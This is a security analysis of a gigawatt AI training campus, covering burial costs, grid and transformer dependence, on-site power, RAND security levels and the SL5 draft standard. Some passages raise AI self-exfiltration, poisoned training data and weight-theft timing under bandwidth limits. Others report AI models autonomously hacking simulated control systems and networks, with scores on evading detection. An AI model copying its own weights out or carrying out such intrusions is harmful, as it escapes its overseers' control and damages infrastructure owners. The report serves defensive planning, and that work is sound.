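Russia has at least one bunker data center, in a former Soviet military installation at Korolyov near Moscow, and companies in Sweden have planned others in old shelters and an underground arms factory. In 2021, Oracle announced one 50 meters underground in Israel, according to ServerNews. These projects show that burial is practical for ordinary cloud services, but they are much smaller than a gigawatt and provide little evidence about how to remove the heat from a facility that size.

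### What underground construction costs

The best-known American cost estimate comes from Larry Hall, whose company Survival Condo sells bunkers. He told Jones that building a data center in a new underground bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the cost of a new one above ground. At that rate, a 100,000-square-foot shell would cost more than $200 million before power, cooling and servers.

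A 3.3-million-square-foot shell for the reference campus would cost about $6.7 billion underground and $3.3 billion above ground, a difference of $3.3 billion after rounding. Most of Hall's customers want far smaller spaces, so his price may not hold at this scale.

ServerNews reports a lower estimate from Denis Patrikeev of the Russian data center consultancy iKS-Consulting. He estimates that excavation, waterproofing and ventilation make a buried data center cost 30 to 40 percent more than a surface one of similar power and reliability. Both estimates can be right, because Hall appears to be pricing the shell, while Patrikeev is comparing complete facilities, whose transformers and chillers cost much the same whether the halls are above or below ground. If the shell is a third of a facility's cost, doubling the shell's cost raises the total by a third.

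A third check is the contract for the abandoned Ukrainian shelters, which was $109 million for 10,000 square meters, or about $1,000 per square foot, half of Hall's price. Ukrainian wages are much lower than American wages, but the agency tended to overpay, and the final cost is unknown because nobody finished the work. The comparison still suggests that $2,000 per square foot is a plausible American price.

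| Assumption for the reference campus | Added cost | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hall: shell costs twice as much | $3.3 billion | 7 percent |
| Patrikeev: everything except servers costs 30 to 40 percent more | $4.8 billion to $6.4 billion | 10 to 13 percent |
| Everything except servers costs twice as much | $16 billion | 32 percent |

The last row is an upper bound that neither man's estimate supports. Servers and networking cost $34 billion in every row, so burial adds only a small percentage to the cost of the whole campus, although it adds a lot to the cost of the buildings.

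Reusing old bunkers and mines can cost less than building new. Hall's cheapest project was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker that cost $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, which is less than he says a new surface building costs. The reference campus would need about 60 bunkers of that size. Large mines have more room. Tenants already rent millions of square feet in SubTropolis, a former limestone mine in Kansas City, including space for a data center. A developer there would save on excavation but would still have to bring in a gigawatt of power and remove a gigawatt of heat.

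The delay from building underground could cost more than the concrete. Hall expects an underground data center to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a one-year delay at the reference campus would put off at least $8.5 billion of computing. The owner could avoid most of that expense by buying the chips later, and would mainly lose profit or, if it were racing a rival, time.

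Whether burial breaks even depends on the kind of attack. Suppose burial adds $5 billion and lasts 20 years, the top of the range ServerNews gives for an underground data center. That is $250 million a year, ignoring interest. If burial halves the loss from a $5 billion attack, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance of attack is above 10 percent, which is far higher than is plausible for Texas in peacetime. If it saves all $34 billion of servers from an attack that would otherwise destroy them, the break-even chance falls to 0.7 percent. Burial makes financial sense only for an owner who expects a serious attempt to destroy the whole campus, which in the United States probably means a war with a major power.

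### Fordow and the limits of depth

In June 2025 the United States attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and one of the best-protected industrial sites in the world. The plant lies inside a mountain under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock. B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on it. Each bomb weighs 30,000 pounds and, by the usual public estimate, can penetrate about 60 meters of earth before exploding.

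The bombers aimed at two ventilation shafts, six bombs at each, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so the attack did not rely on breaking through the rock. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack. The first bomb at each shaft was meant to remove the cap, and the next four were meant to fly down the shaft and explode inside. Caine said the blast was meant to travel through the open tunnels and destroy the equipment.

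Officials disagreed about how much damage the strikes did. President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. In an early assessment that leaked within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged with low confidence that the strikes had set the nuclear program back by only a few months and had sealed entrances without collapsing the underground halls. The director of the CIA then said that rebuilding key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon estimated the setback at one to two years. In July, officials told NBC News that a later assessment had found Fordow mostly destroyed and two other sites less badly damaged.

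The claims differed partly because they addressed different questions. The estimates of months and years were for Iran's whole nuclear program, which also depended on uranium and machines elsewhere, not for the condition of one hall. Nobody outside Iran could inspect Fordow when officials made these claims. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, judged that its centrifuges were no longer working, because strong vibration wrecks machines that spin so fast.

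Chips would withstand vibration better than centrifuges, but a data center is also vulnerable at its openings. If the most cautious assessment was right and the bombs only sealed the entrances, a data center in the same mountain would still have lost its power, cooling and staff access, though its chips might have survived to be dug out later. If Caine's account of the blast inside the tunnels was right, the chips would not have survived either.

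The openings also depend on the cooling method. Air cooling for a gigawatt needs shafts with a combined area of more than 16,000 square meters, far too large to cap or to fit with valves that close against a blast. Liquid cooling could use ten pipes in each direction, which are much easier to seal and can bend on the way down so that no bomb has a straight path to the hall.

Very few attackers could repeat the Fordow strike. It required a bomb that only the B-2 carries in service and, according to Caine, 15 years of study of the site by specialist officers. Neither Russia nor China is known to have a conventional bomb that large that it could deliver to Texas. If the owner of an American campus had already decided to bury the data halls, going as deep as Fordow would add little protection, and the owner could instead spend the money on extra pipes and on cooling plants set far apart.

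## Electricity and other supplies from outside the site

A campus with guards, interceptors and buried data halls would still stop running if its electricity failed. The power lines, pipelines, water mains and fiber-optic cables that serve it cross miles of land that the owner does not control and that guards at the fence cannot watch.

### What a campus needs from outside

Electricity is the outside supply the campus needs most urgently. It arrives over high-voltage lines from a grid substation, which may be miles away and belong to a utility. Utilities keep spare poles and towers, and crews can usually repair a damaged line within days. A substation can take far longer to repair because large transformers are hard to replace.

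If the grid fails, running the reference campus at full power on diesel generators would take about 1.7 million gallons of fuel a day (24 million kilowatt-hours ÷ about 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon). Delivering that much would take about 190 tanker trucks a day, or one every eight minutes. Diesel therefore suits outages of hours or a few days, as long as the roads stay open.

An efficient gas plant of the same size burns roughly 150 million cubic feet of gas a day. The gas comes by pipeline, and few plants store any. Gas and electricity supplies also depend on each other. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, gas wells and power plants froze. When grid operators cut power to prevent the grid from collapsing, some gas facilities lost their electricity, which reduced the fuel supply further.

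If the campus uses cooling towers, it needs water as urgently as power, and the towers would evaporate about 9.5 million gallons a day. According to the American Security Project, most water systems serving large groups of data centers are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with outdated control systems and few IT staff. An owner can dig a pond to hold a few days' supply, or use dry coolers, which need very little water but more electricity.

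Of the supplies from outside the site, fiber matters least to a training run, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the campus. But a data center that answers users' requests is useless without a fiber connection. Crews can splice a cut cable in hours or days, and a second cable on a separate route costs little compared with a $50 billion campus.

### What a power failure does to a training run

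When the power goes out, everything in the chips' working memory disappears. Developers limit the loss by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. A checkpoint typically takes up 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work at risk, but each one takes time. A common rule for the best interval is T = √(2dM), where d is the time to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every 186 minutes. If saving took one minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes, and an average failure would destroy about ten minutes of work. The reference campus costs about $970,000 an hour to own and run, so the lost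 work would cost roughly $160,000. Developers already have to plan for faults every few hours, and a power cut destroys little more work than an ordinary fault.

Restarting costs more because staff have to bring back the cooling, start thousands of servers and replace the ones that fail to start. If that takes eight hours, the idle campus costs its owner almost $8 million, even if the grid was down for only a few minutes.

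### Two attacks on American substations

The 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation in California caused more than $15 million in damage. Its owner, the utility PG&E, avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, but took 27 days to return the substation to service. PG&E could repair the equipment, so it did not have to wait years for a full set of new transformers. A campus that depended on one such substation could not reroute power, and 27 idle days would cost the reference campus about $630 million, some 40 times the cost of the damage at Metcalf.

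PG&E then announced that it would spend $100 million over three years on substation security. In August 2014, burglars got into Metcalf anyway and stole construction equipment. Later that year, federal regulators approved a national standard that requires the owners of the most important substations to assess the threats to them and write security plans, but it sets no minimum for walls or guards.

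In December 2022, an attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, and Duke Energy needed four days to restore service. Regulators then ordered the organization that writes the grid's reliability rules to review the 2014 standard for substation security. The organization recommended against extending the standard to more substations, so it may not cover a smaller substation that supplies a data center.

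### Waiting for transformers and turbines

Large transformers now take more than two years to arrive. POWER Magazine cites a mid-2025 survey in which waits averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. In 2021 the average wait was around 50 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The longest waits have reached four years, according to the International Energy Agency, cited in Fazal's *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026* (2026). Waits for switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits, averaged 44 weeks, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

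The transformer shortage will ease slowly. Hitachi Energy's new $528 million factory in Mississippi will start production in 2029, and a large Siemens Energy expansion in India will start between 2030 and 2032. Buying the machinery for a new factory can itself take two to four years, and manufacturers often build each transformer to a project's own design, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). An unused transformer found elsewhere may therefore have the wrong voltage or dimensions.

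The wait for gas turbines is longer. At the time of its July 2026 results, GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The 116-gigawatt backlog consisted of 53 gigawatts of firm orders and 63 of reservations (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). The company expected to be building 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter. At that rate the backlog would take almost six years to build, though GE Vernova plans to reach 30 gigawatts a year in 2030. Siemens Energy was sold out until fiscal 2028, and the following two years were filling quickly, according to S&P Global.

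These waits matter more to an owner than the price of the equipment. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing.

| Outage of the whole reference campus | Length | Cost of idleness |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour grid failure and eight-hour restart | 9 hours | $9 million |
| As long as Moore County's | 4 days | $93 million |
| As long as Metcalf's | 27 days | $630 million |
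| Average wait for a large transformer | 128 weeks | $21 billion |

The last row is a worst case, because an owner would reduce the loss by renting generators, buying second-hand equipment and running whatever part of the campus still had power. Even a tenth of the loss in that row would be $2.1 billion.

### What spares would cost

An Energy Department study estimated that large transformers cost $2 million to $7.5 million each in 2010. POWER Magazine reports that prices have risen 77 percent since 2019, which would make the range about $3.5 million to $13 million today if prices did not change between 2010 and 2019. If the reference campus has 20 large transformers and each costs $10 million, four spares would cost $40 million. That is 0.08 percent of the campus's price and less than the cost of leaving the campus idle for two days.

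If losing a transformer idled a twentieth of the campus for 128 weeks, it would cost about $1 billion, so a $10 million spare transformer is worth buying if the chance of needing it during its lifetime is above 1 percent. Storms and ordinary breakdowns alone might push the chance above that level. Spares should stand well away from the transformers they would replace, so that one attack cannot destroy both.

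Data center companies could also pool spare transformers, but only if they first agreed on standard designs. Since 2006, many American utilities have belonged to a similar program, which obliges them to sell one another spare transformers after a terrorist attack.

Spare turbines are much more expensive. In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, gave $2,500 per kilowatt as "a practical illustration" of the American market, according to Utility Dive. That figure probably covers a complete power plant, because a turbine alone costs far less. At that price, if the campus needed four 250-megawatt units and its owner built a fifth, the extra unit would cost about $625 million, or 1.25 percent of the campus's price. The owner could recover some of that by selling power to the grid. Two Kentucky utilities had to pay GE Vernova $25 million just to reserve one turbine for a plant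 due to open in 2030, GridLab (2026) reports.

### How a campus islands itself

To switch from grid power to its own generators and back, a campus would go through five steps:

1. Sensors detect that the grid's voltage or frequency has left its normal range, and circuit breakers disconnect the campus.
2. Batteries take over within a fraction of a second.
3. Generators that were off start up. Those already running stop following the grid's frequency of 60 hertz and begin to set their own.
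4. A controller compares supply with demand and pauses computing jobs if there isn't enough power.
5. Once the grid recovers, the controller matches the campus's voltage, frequency and timing to it before reconnecting.

The hard part of running a data center on a few turbines is keeping supply equal to demand. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips pause or resume together, a data center's demand can change by tens of megawatts. A national grid absorbs such changes easily, but a few turbines may not be able to.

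Losing a generator is worse. Suppose five 250-megawatt turbines share a gigawatt of load and one fails, leaving a shortage of 200 megawatts. The frequency falls by 60 × P ÷ (2 × H × S) hertz per second, where P is the shortage, S is the capacity of the remaining turbines, and H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. With H at 4 seconds, a typical value, the frequency drops by 60 × 200 ÷ (2 × 4 × 1,000) = 1.5 hertz per second. Protective equipment commonly disconnects turbines at around 57 hertz, so the island could lose all power in two seconds. The other four turbines have enough capacity to cover the shortage but cannot raise their output that fast, so batteries would have to supply the missing power.

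Islanding can also disrupt the grid, which suddenly has more power than it needs. The American Security Project reports that data centers have disconnected unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids, which led to changes in how large sites are modeled, monitored and commissioned. An owner should test the whole islanding sequence with the real computers running, although each test risks interrupting them.

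### Gas, batteries and small reactors

| On-site source | Size for one gigawatt | Fuel on site | New exposure | Likely delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Five 250-megawatt units, including a spare | None without oil or gas tanks | Pipeline; more outdoor equipment | 2031 for a new large GE Vernova unit |
| Batteries | 4 gigawatt-hours for four hours | A few hours' charge | Fire; networked controls | Much sooner than large turbines |
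| Small reactors | 50 of 20 megawatts, or 1,000 of 1 megawatt | Years | Radioactive material that needs guarding | First units planned for 2027 and 2028; a gigawatt probably in the 2030s |

Of the three, only gas can run a gigawatt campus for weeks this decade, and only for owners who already have turbines or a place in the queue for them. Smaller turbines and engines can arrive sooner but usually burn more fuel for the same power. Turbines that can also burn oil would keep the campus running through a pipeline failure until its stored oil ran out.

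On-site generation puts the power supply inside the fence, where guards can watch it, but it also gives attackers more equipment to target on the campus. Protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other exterior equipment at data centers, according to the American Security Project.

Batteries need to be recharged during a long outage. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, argues for combining batteries with solar panels and some gas. The panels would supply about 90 percent of the energy, making the gas pipeline much less important. But a 500-megawatt site would need 19.7 square miles of panels, so the reference campus would need about 39 square miles, or 18 times the area of the Army's plot at Fort Bliss. Reinhardt also concedes that the control software does not yet exist, that many of the devices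 communicate insecurely, and that he knew of no data center running this way in August 2025.

Reactors depend least on fuel deliveries. Westinghouse designed its eVinci reactor to run for eight years without refueling, so a blockade of roads and pipelines would hardly matter. But these reactors are small. The five designs the Army chose in August 2026 include one of 1 megawatt and one of 20, according to World Nuclear News' *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* (2026). Radiant, which makes the smallest, has an agreement worth up to $750 million for up to 15 reactors, or $50 million per megawatt. At that price, a gigawatt of reactors would cost $50 billion, as much as the reference campus, though the price includes development and later units should cost less.

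### The reactor projects in 2026

By late summer 2026, no reactor in these programs was supplying a data center. The closest project is at Idaho National Laboratory, where the company Aalo started a chain reaction in a test reactor on July 4. This was a "zero-power" test, which produced almost no heat and no electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026), Aalo has begun work on a second reactor, which it plans to use to supply 10 megawatts to a data center there in 2027. If Aalo succeeds, the second reactor could also meet Trump's goal of a working reactor at an Energy Department site by late November 2027.

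The customer is Crusoe, Abilene's builder, which will install one of its small modular data centers. The two companies will run a six-month trial to test how steadily the reactor works and how well it follows changes in the computers' demand, according to Fierce Network's *Neocloud Crusoe puts Aalo nuclear power to the AI data center test*. They hope to power commercial data centers by 2029. Aalo would need 100 ten-megawatt reactors to supply the whole reference campus.

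Four other test reactors in the Energy Department's pilot program had sustained chain reactions by August. Patel (2026) reports in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* that the latest, Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas, tests the production of isotopes. These tests show that American companies can now build small reactors quickly, but producing steady output for months is harder and matters more to a data center.

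The Army's reactor program, Janus, is meant to supply bases with power "without relying on potentially vulnerable external grids", as Army Secretary Dan Driscoll put it in the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). It will pay five companies up to $2.2 billion between 2027 and 2031, as they meet technical goals, to build and run the reactors. Two of the program's five bases, Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, are also among those where the Army wants data centers. But the Army expects only a little more than 20 reactors in total, and 20 of the largest design would produce 400 megawatts, less than half of what the reference campus needs. The first reactor should be running by September 2028, but BWXT, which makes the 20-megawatt design, does not expect to start its reactor until the early 2030s.

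### How far federal land helps

The main advantage of federal land is space. Energy Department sites and large bases have room for power plants, fuel tanks, ponds and a second substation, and some sites, such as Paducah, already have transmission lines. Reinhardt's 39 square miles of solar panels would cover less than 5 percent of Idaho National Laboratory's land. But the plots in the leases are much smaller, and a company can also build its own power plant on private land, as at Abilene.

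Federal ownership does not move a project up the queue for turbines or transformers. According to the American Security Project, a House bill, H.R. 5927, would extend to some AI projects the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defense orders ahead of others. If the bill passed, a campus it covered could replace a destroyed transformer much sooner, but a utility or hospital elsewhere would wait longer for its own.

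The government's reasons for wanting on-site power also limit the benefit. The Energy Department wants new computing capacity quickly, and a single gas plant on a single pipeline is enough for that. The Army wants its bases to keep working, and its 14-day rule protects the base even if the data center has to shut down. Neither aim requires a developer to keep spare transformers, store fuel for the computers or bring in power by two separate routes. Either agency could add these requirements to a lease. Four spare transformers and one spare generating unit would add about $665 million, or 1.3 percent, to the price of the reference campus, although a turbine ordered today might not arrive until 2031.

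## Cyberattack and theft of model weights

An attacker on another continent can steal a model through the fiber-optic cables that connect a data center to its users, without entering the campus. An intruder who reached the right server and could send data out at 10 gigabits a second could copy all of a trillion-parameter model's weights, about two terabytes, in 27 minutes.

### What physical control adds

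*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report that introduced the five security levels, lists 38 ways to steal weights. Only seven involve unauthorized physical access, from planting a portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. In one of the seven, a thief gets hold of a device that the company keeps away from the data center, where the site's fences don't protect it. Most of the other 31 methods use stolen passwords, flaws in software, bribed employees or compromised suppliers.

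Walls and guards help prevent attacks that require physical access to the equipment, because they control who and what enters the data hall. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into. A visitor with a few minutes alone in the hall could attach something similar, swap a part or hide a microphone.

Physical control also protects against signals that leak from equipment. Computers give off faint radio waves, and their power use varies with their work. An attacker with a good receiver nearby can sometimes recover data from these signals. Governments use the name TEMPEST for both the problem and the measures against it. A large site keeps receivers farther away, and a radio signal in open air is 10,000 times weaker at one kilometer than at ten meters. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how practical such attacks are.

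### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each attack method against an ordinary technology company. They then matched defenses to the weakest class of attacker that could plausibly use each method. The defenses are grouped into levels, and each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

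| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use a model without copying it; two independent layers of security |
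| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it is less confident about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore an informed but untested target. In 2024 RAND judged that it was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

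The scale also measures protection against theft alone. A campus could reach SL5 on RAND's definition with every chiller and transformer exposed to drones.

### The SL5 draft standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, published the first draft of a standard for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main scenario is a developer with models that can almost do AI research by themselves, which a rival state would badly want to copy or stop.

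The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Most other controls will build on IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that work with secret information.

The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which covers the rooms where American agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence. All equipment on the protected network must be in a "Red Zone", a room with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing and radio shielding. Wireless devices are forbidden. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be sealed and shielded. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in. Guards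 must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away.

Racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. That is a million times the reduction from moving the receiver from ten meters to a kilometer away. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines fills about 3,600 racks, so the reference campus could need thousands of shielded enclosures. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the full 100 decibels is necessary.

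Pipes, cables and air ducts must also pass through the walls without leaving gaps in the shielding. An intelligence agency's meeting room needs only a few small openings, but the reference campus has to move 24 cubic meters of cooling water a second. Liquid cooling makes this easier, just as it makes it easier to bury a data center.

### Isolated networks and new chips

Under the draft, the protected network has no connection to the internet. The weights are stored within it in smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, which run only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. Each enclave must be in a single facility.

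Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even thieves who defeat every other defense need a long time to copy the model. The draft does not specify the limit. At one megabit per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 185 days. Thieves willing to accept a slightly worse model could compress the weights to a quarter of their size and finish in 46 days, so the owner would have to account for compression when setting the limit.

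Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Backups are still fairly easy, since a two-terabyte model fits on one drive, but training one model at several sites becomes much harder, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may become infeasible. Spreading a campus out, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do, protects it better against missiles but makes it harder to isolate.

Under the chip requirements, the chip must stay secure even if an attacker already controls the server around it. It must hold its own encryption keys, block the server from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, refuse to run unsigned code and detect tampering. These protections should limit what a thief could learn through the baseboard management controllers that worry Harris and Harris.

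Current chips do not meet the standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial makers generally do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks. Designers have to add the missing features before a chip goes into production, so an owner who fills the reference campus with today's machines might have to replace much of its $34 billion of equipment to comply.

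### What the draft leaves open

Nobody has a reliable way to find malicious material hidden in training data, which could corrupt a model even in the most secure building. The draft instructs developers to keep outside data in a separate area, screen it, have people review anything suspicious, and fund more research. It also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, but leaves open whether any long-distance link could resist a leading state.

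A company's own security chief would certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. The same company would pay for any repairs, which could give the chief a reason to overlook problems. They also doubt that private background checks are adequate. This version has no measures designed specifically to stop an AI model from copying itself out, though many of the defenses against spies would also apply.

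Isolation protects model weights better than it protects ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a valuable technique can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The draft protects research code as well as models, but researchers still know the ideas when they leave the Red Zone.

### What a federal site already provides

| SL5 requirement | On leased federal land |
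|---|---|
| Fences and checks around the building | Partly, if the plot stays inside the base's fence |
| Alarm response in 5 or 15 minutes | Only if guards are close by and have orders to respond |
| Sealed and shielded rooms | Tenant must build them |
| Isolated network and enclaves | Tenant must build them |
| Chips with the required protections | Not yet on the market |
| Government encryption devices and trusted chip factories | Only for government contractors |

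Federal land mostly helps with the first two rows of the table, and even there the benefit depends on the lease. Idaho National Laboratory is about 30 miles across, and a patrol car at 60 miles an hour covers five miles in five minutes, so a guard force on the far side of the site could not meet either time limit.

Access to encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency, the benefit in the last row, may be worth more than the land. Companies that work for the government can get these devices, which meet a higher standard than the ones the draft requires. A lease alone does not appear to make a tenant a government contractor. A developer that also sold computing to the Army, as Carlyle might at Fort Bliss, would have a stronger case for getting the devices, and so would a contractor with its data center on private land.

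### Attacks on cooling and power controls

Some attackers want to sabotage the equipment rather than steal the weights. The controllers that run chillers, pumps, generators and circuit breakers take commands over a network, so an intruder who gains access to them can stop or damage equipment without entering the campus.

In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, now one of the four federal data center sites, wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands to its electrical controls. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. The attackers apparently used portable drives to get it inside.

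Losing cooling affects a data center within minutes. If the reference campus had 5,000 tonnes of water in its cooling loops and the chillers stopped, a gigawatt of heat would warm the water by 10°C in about three and a half minutes. Modern chips slow down or switch off before they burn, so the likely result is an outage and a slow restart. Generators and transformers are a greater concern, because faulty switching can damage them and a new large transformer takes more than two years to arrive.

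Protection here is mostly conventional engineering. An owner can keep the control network separate from the internet and office computers, and fit safety devices that software cannot override, such as thermal cutouts and mechanical relays. Staff should also be able to run the plant by hand. These measures cost little compared with a $50 billion campus, though maintenance companies that now log in remotely would have to send people to the site.

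The draft SL5 standard lists availability among its goals, but its detailed rules mostly concern data, and how to separate the power and cooling of different Red Zones is still an open question. The Army wants developers' power plants to back up its bases, so an intruder who got into the campus's generator controls could leave the base without power as well.

AI models have begun to succeed at such attacks in simulation. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a British government simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries.

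### The UK test of December 2026

Two OpenAI models have since broken into a much harder target without human help, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). Zero Energy is the British institute's most difficult simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

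*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the test network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find.

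The models had an easier task than a real intruder would because OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real intruder has to avoid being noticed, and the models have improved less at that. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 percent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but failed against fully hardened ones.

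The result still weakens an assumption behind RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by their resources because rare skills used to be expensive. At $168 a run, $1 million pays for about 6,000 runs. Criminals using an equally capable model without safeguards could attempt attacks that RAND expected only from better-funded groups, so a campus designed to stop criminals may now need a higher security level.

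Whether criminals will get such a model depends partly on how capable freely downloadable models become, since users can remove their safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability, and a later comparison found smaller gaps. The institute cautions that these results do not show whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

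Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic so far. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's November finding that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September but exploited no new weaknesses. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the agency advised organizations to expose less to the internet. An isolated training campus would follow that advice to an extreme.

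### What isolation costs

The draft standard does not estimate how much money or time SL5 would take. RAND says in general terms that each higher security level requires greater compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency. Its experts disagreed most about measures that slow people down. Some thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. In May 2025, Anthropic announced early limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights.

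The reference campus gives a sense of scale:

| Assumed effect of SL5 | Cost to the reference campus |
|---|---|
| Encryption and checks use 5 percent of computing | $425 million a year |
| One more day offline because repairs take longer | $23 million each time |
| Everything except servers costs 10 percent more | $1.6 billion once |

The percentages are illustrative, but they suggest lost computing could matter more than concrete and shielding. Over four years, the first row would cost slightly more than the last. The extra day in the middle row is realistic because, under RAND's SL5 measures, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

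Researchers would also lose time, because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave. Someone who now changes a line and reruns the program would have to wait for testing and a signature. To reduce the delay, Thiergart and colleagues let AI models run experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the protected network. This suits a company whose AI does most of the research better than one that relies on people to experiment. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which could shift some of the development cost from companies to taxpayers.

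It is hard to tell how far the leading developers have to go, because none of the sources cited here establishes any company's level in 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no company met even SL3. *Security* (Thiergart, May 2025) said that the laboratories' levels were not public. RAND's 2026 report on technical know-how says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. No company can meet SL5 as the draft defines it, because the chips it calls for are not available.

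### Training and serving customers

Isolation seems to suit training much better than serving customers. A training run takes in data and produces one set of weights, and little has to leave the building during the months in between, but a public service has to continuously answer requests from unknown users over the internet. RAND's SL5 measures exempt weights in production use from full isolation because nobody yet knows how to run a public service that way.

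A limit on outgoing data can be much lower for a model with few users. A token, the unit of text a model produces, takes up about 4 bytes. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, a limit of one megabit a second allows about 600 users at once, which may be enough for a company's own researchers. A million simultaneous users need 1.6 gigabits a second, and at that rate two terabytes of weights could leave in under three hours. Compressing the text would reduce the rate needed, but not by a factor of a thousand.

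Isolating the training site achieves little if the same weights then go to a dozen ordinary data centers, which is why Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted equal protection for both kinds of site. This is a problem for models that a developer sells access to. It is less of a problem for a model that the developer keeps for its own research, which is the case the SL5 draft is mainly about. A company could isolate its strongest model and sell access to weaker ones.

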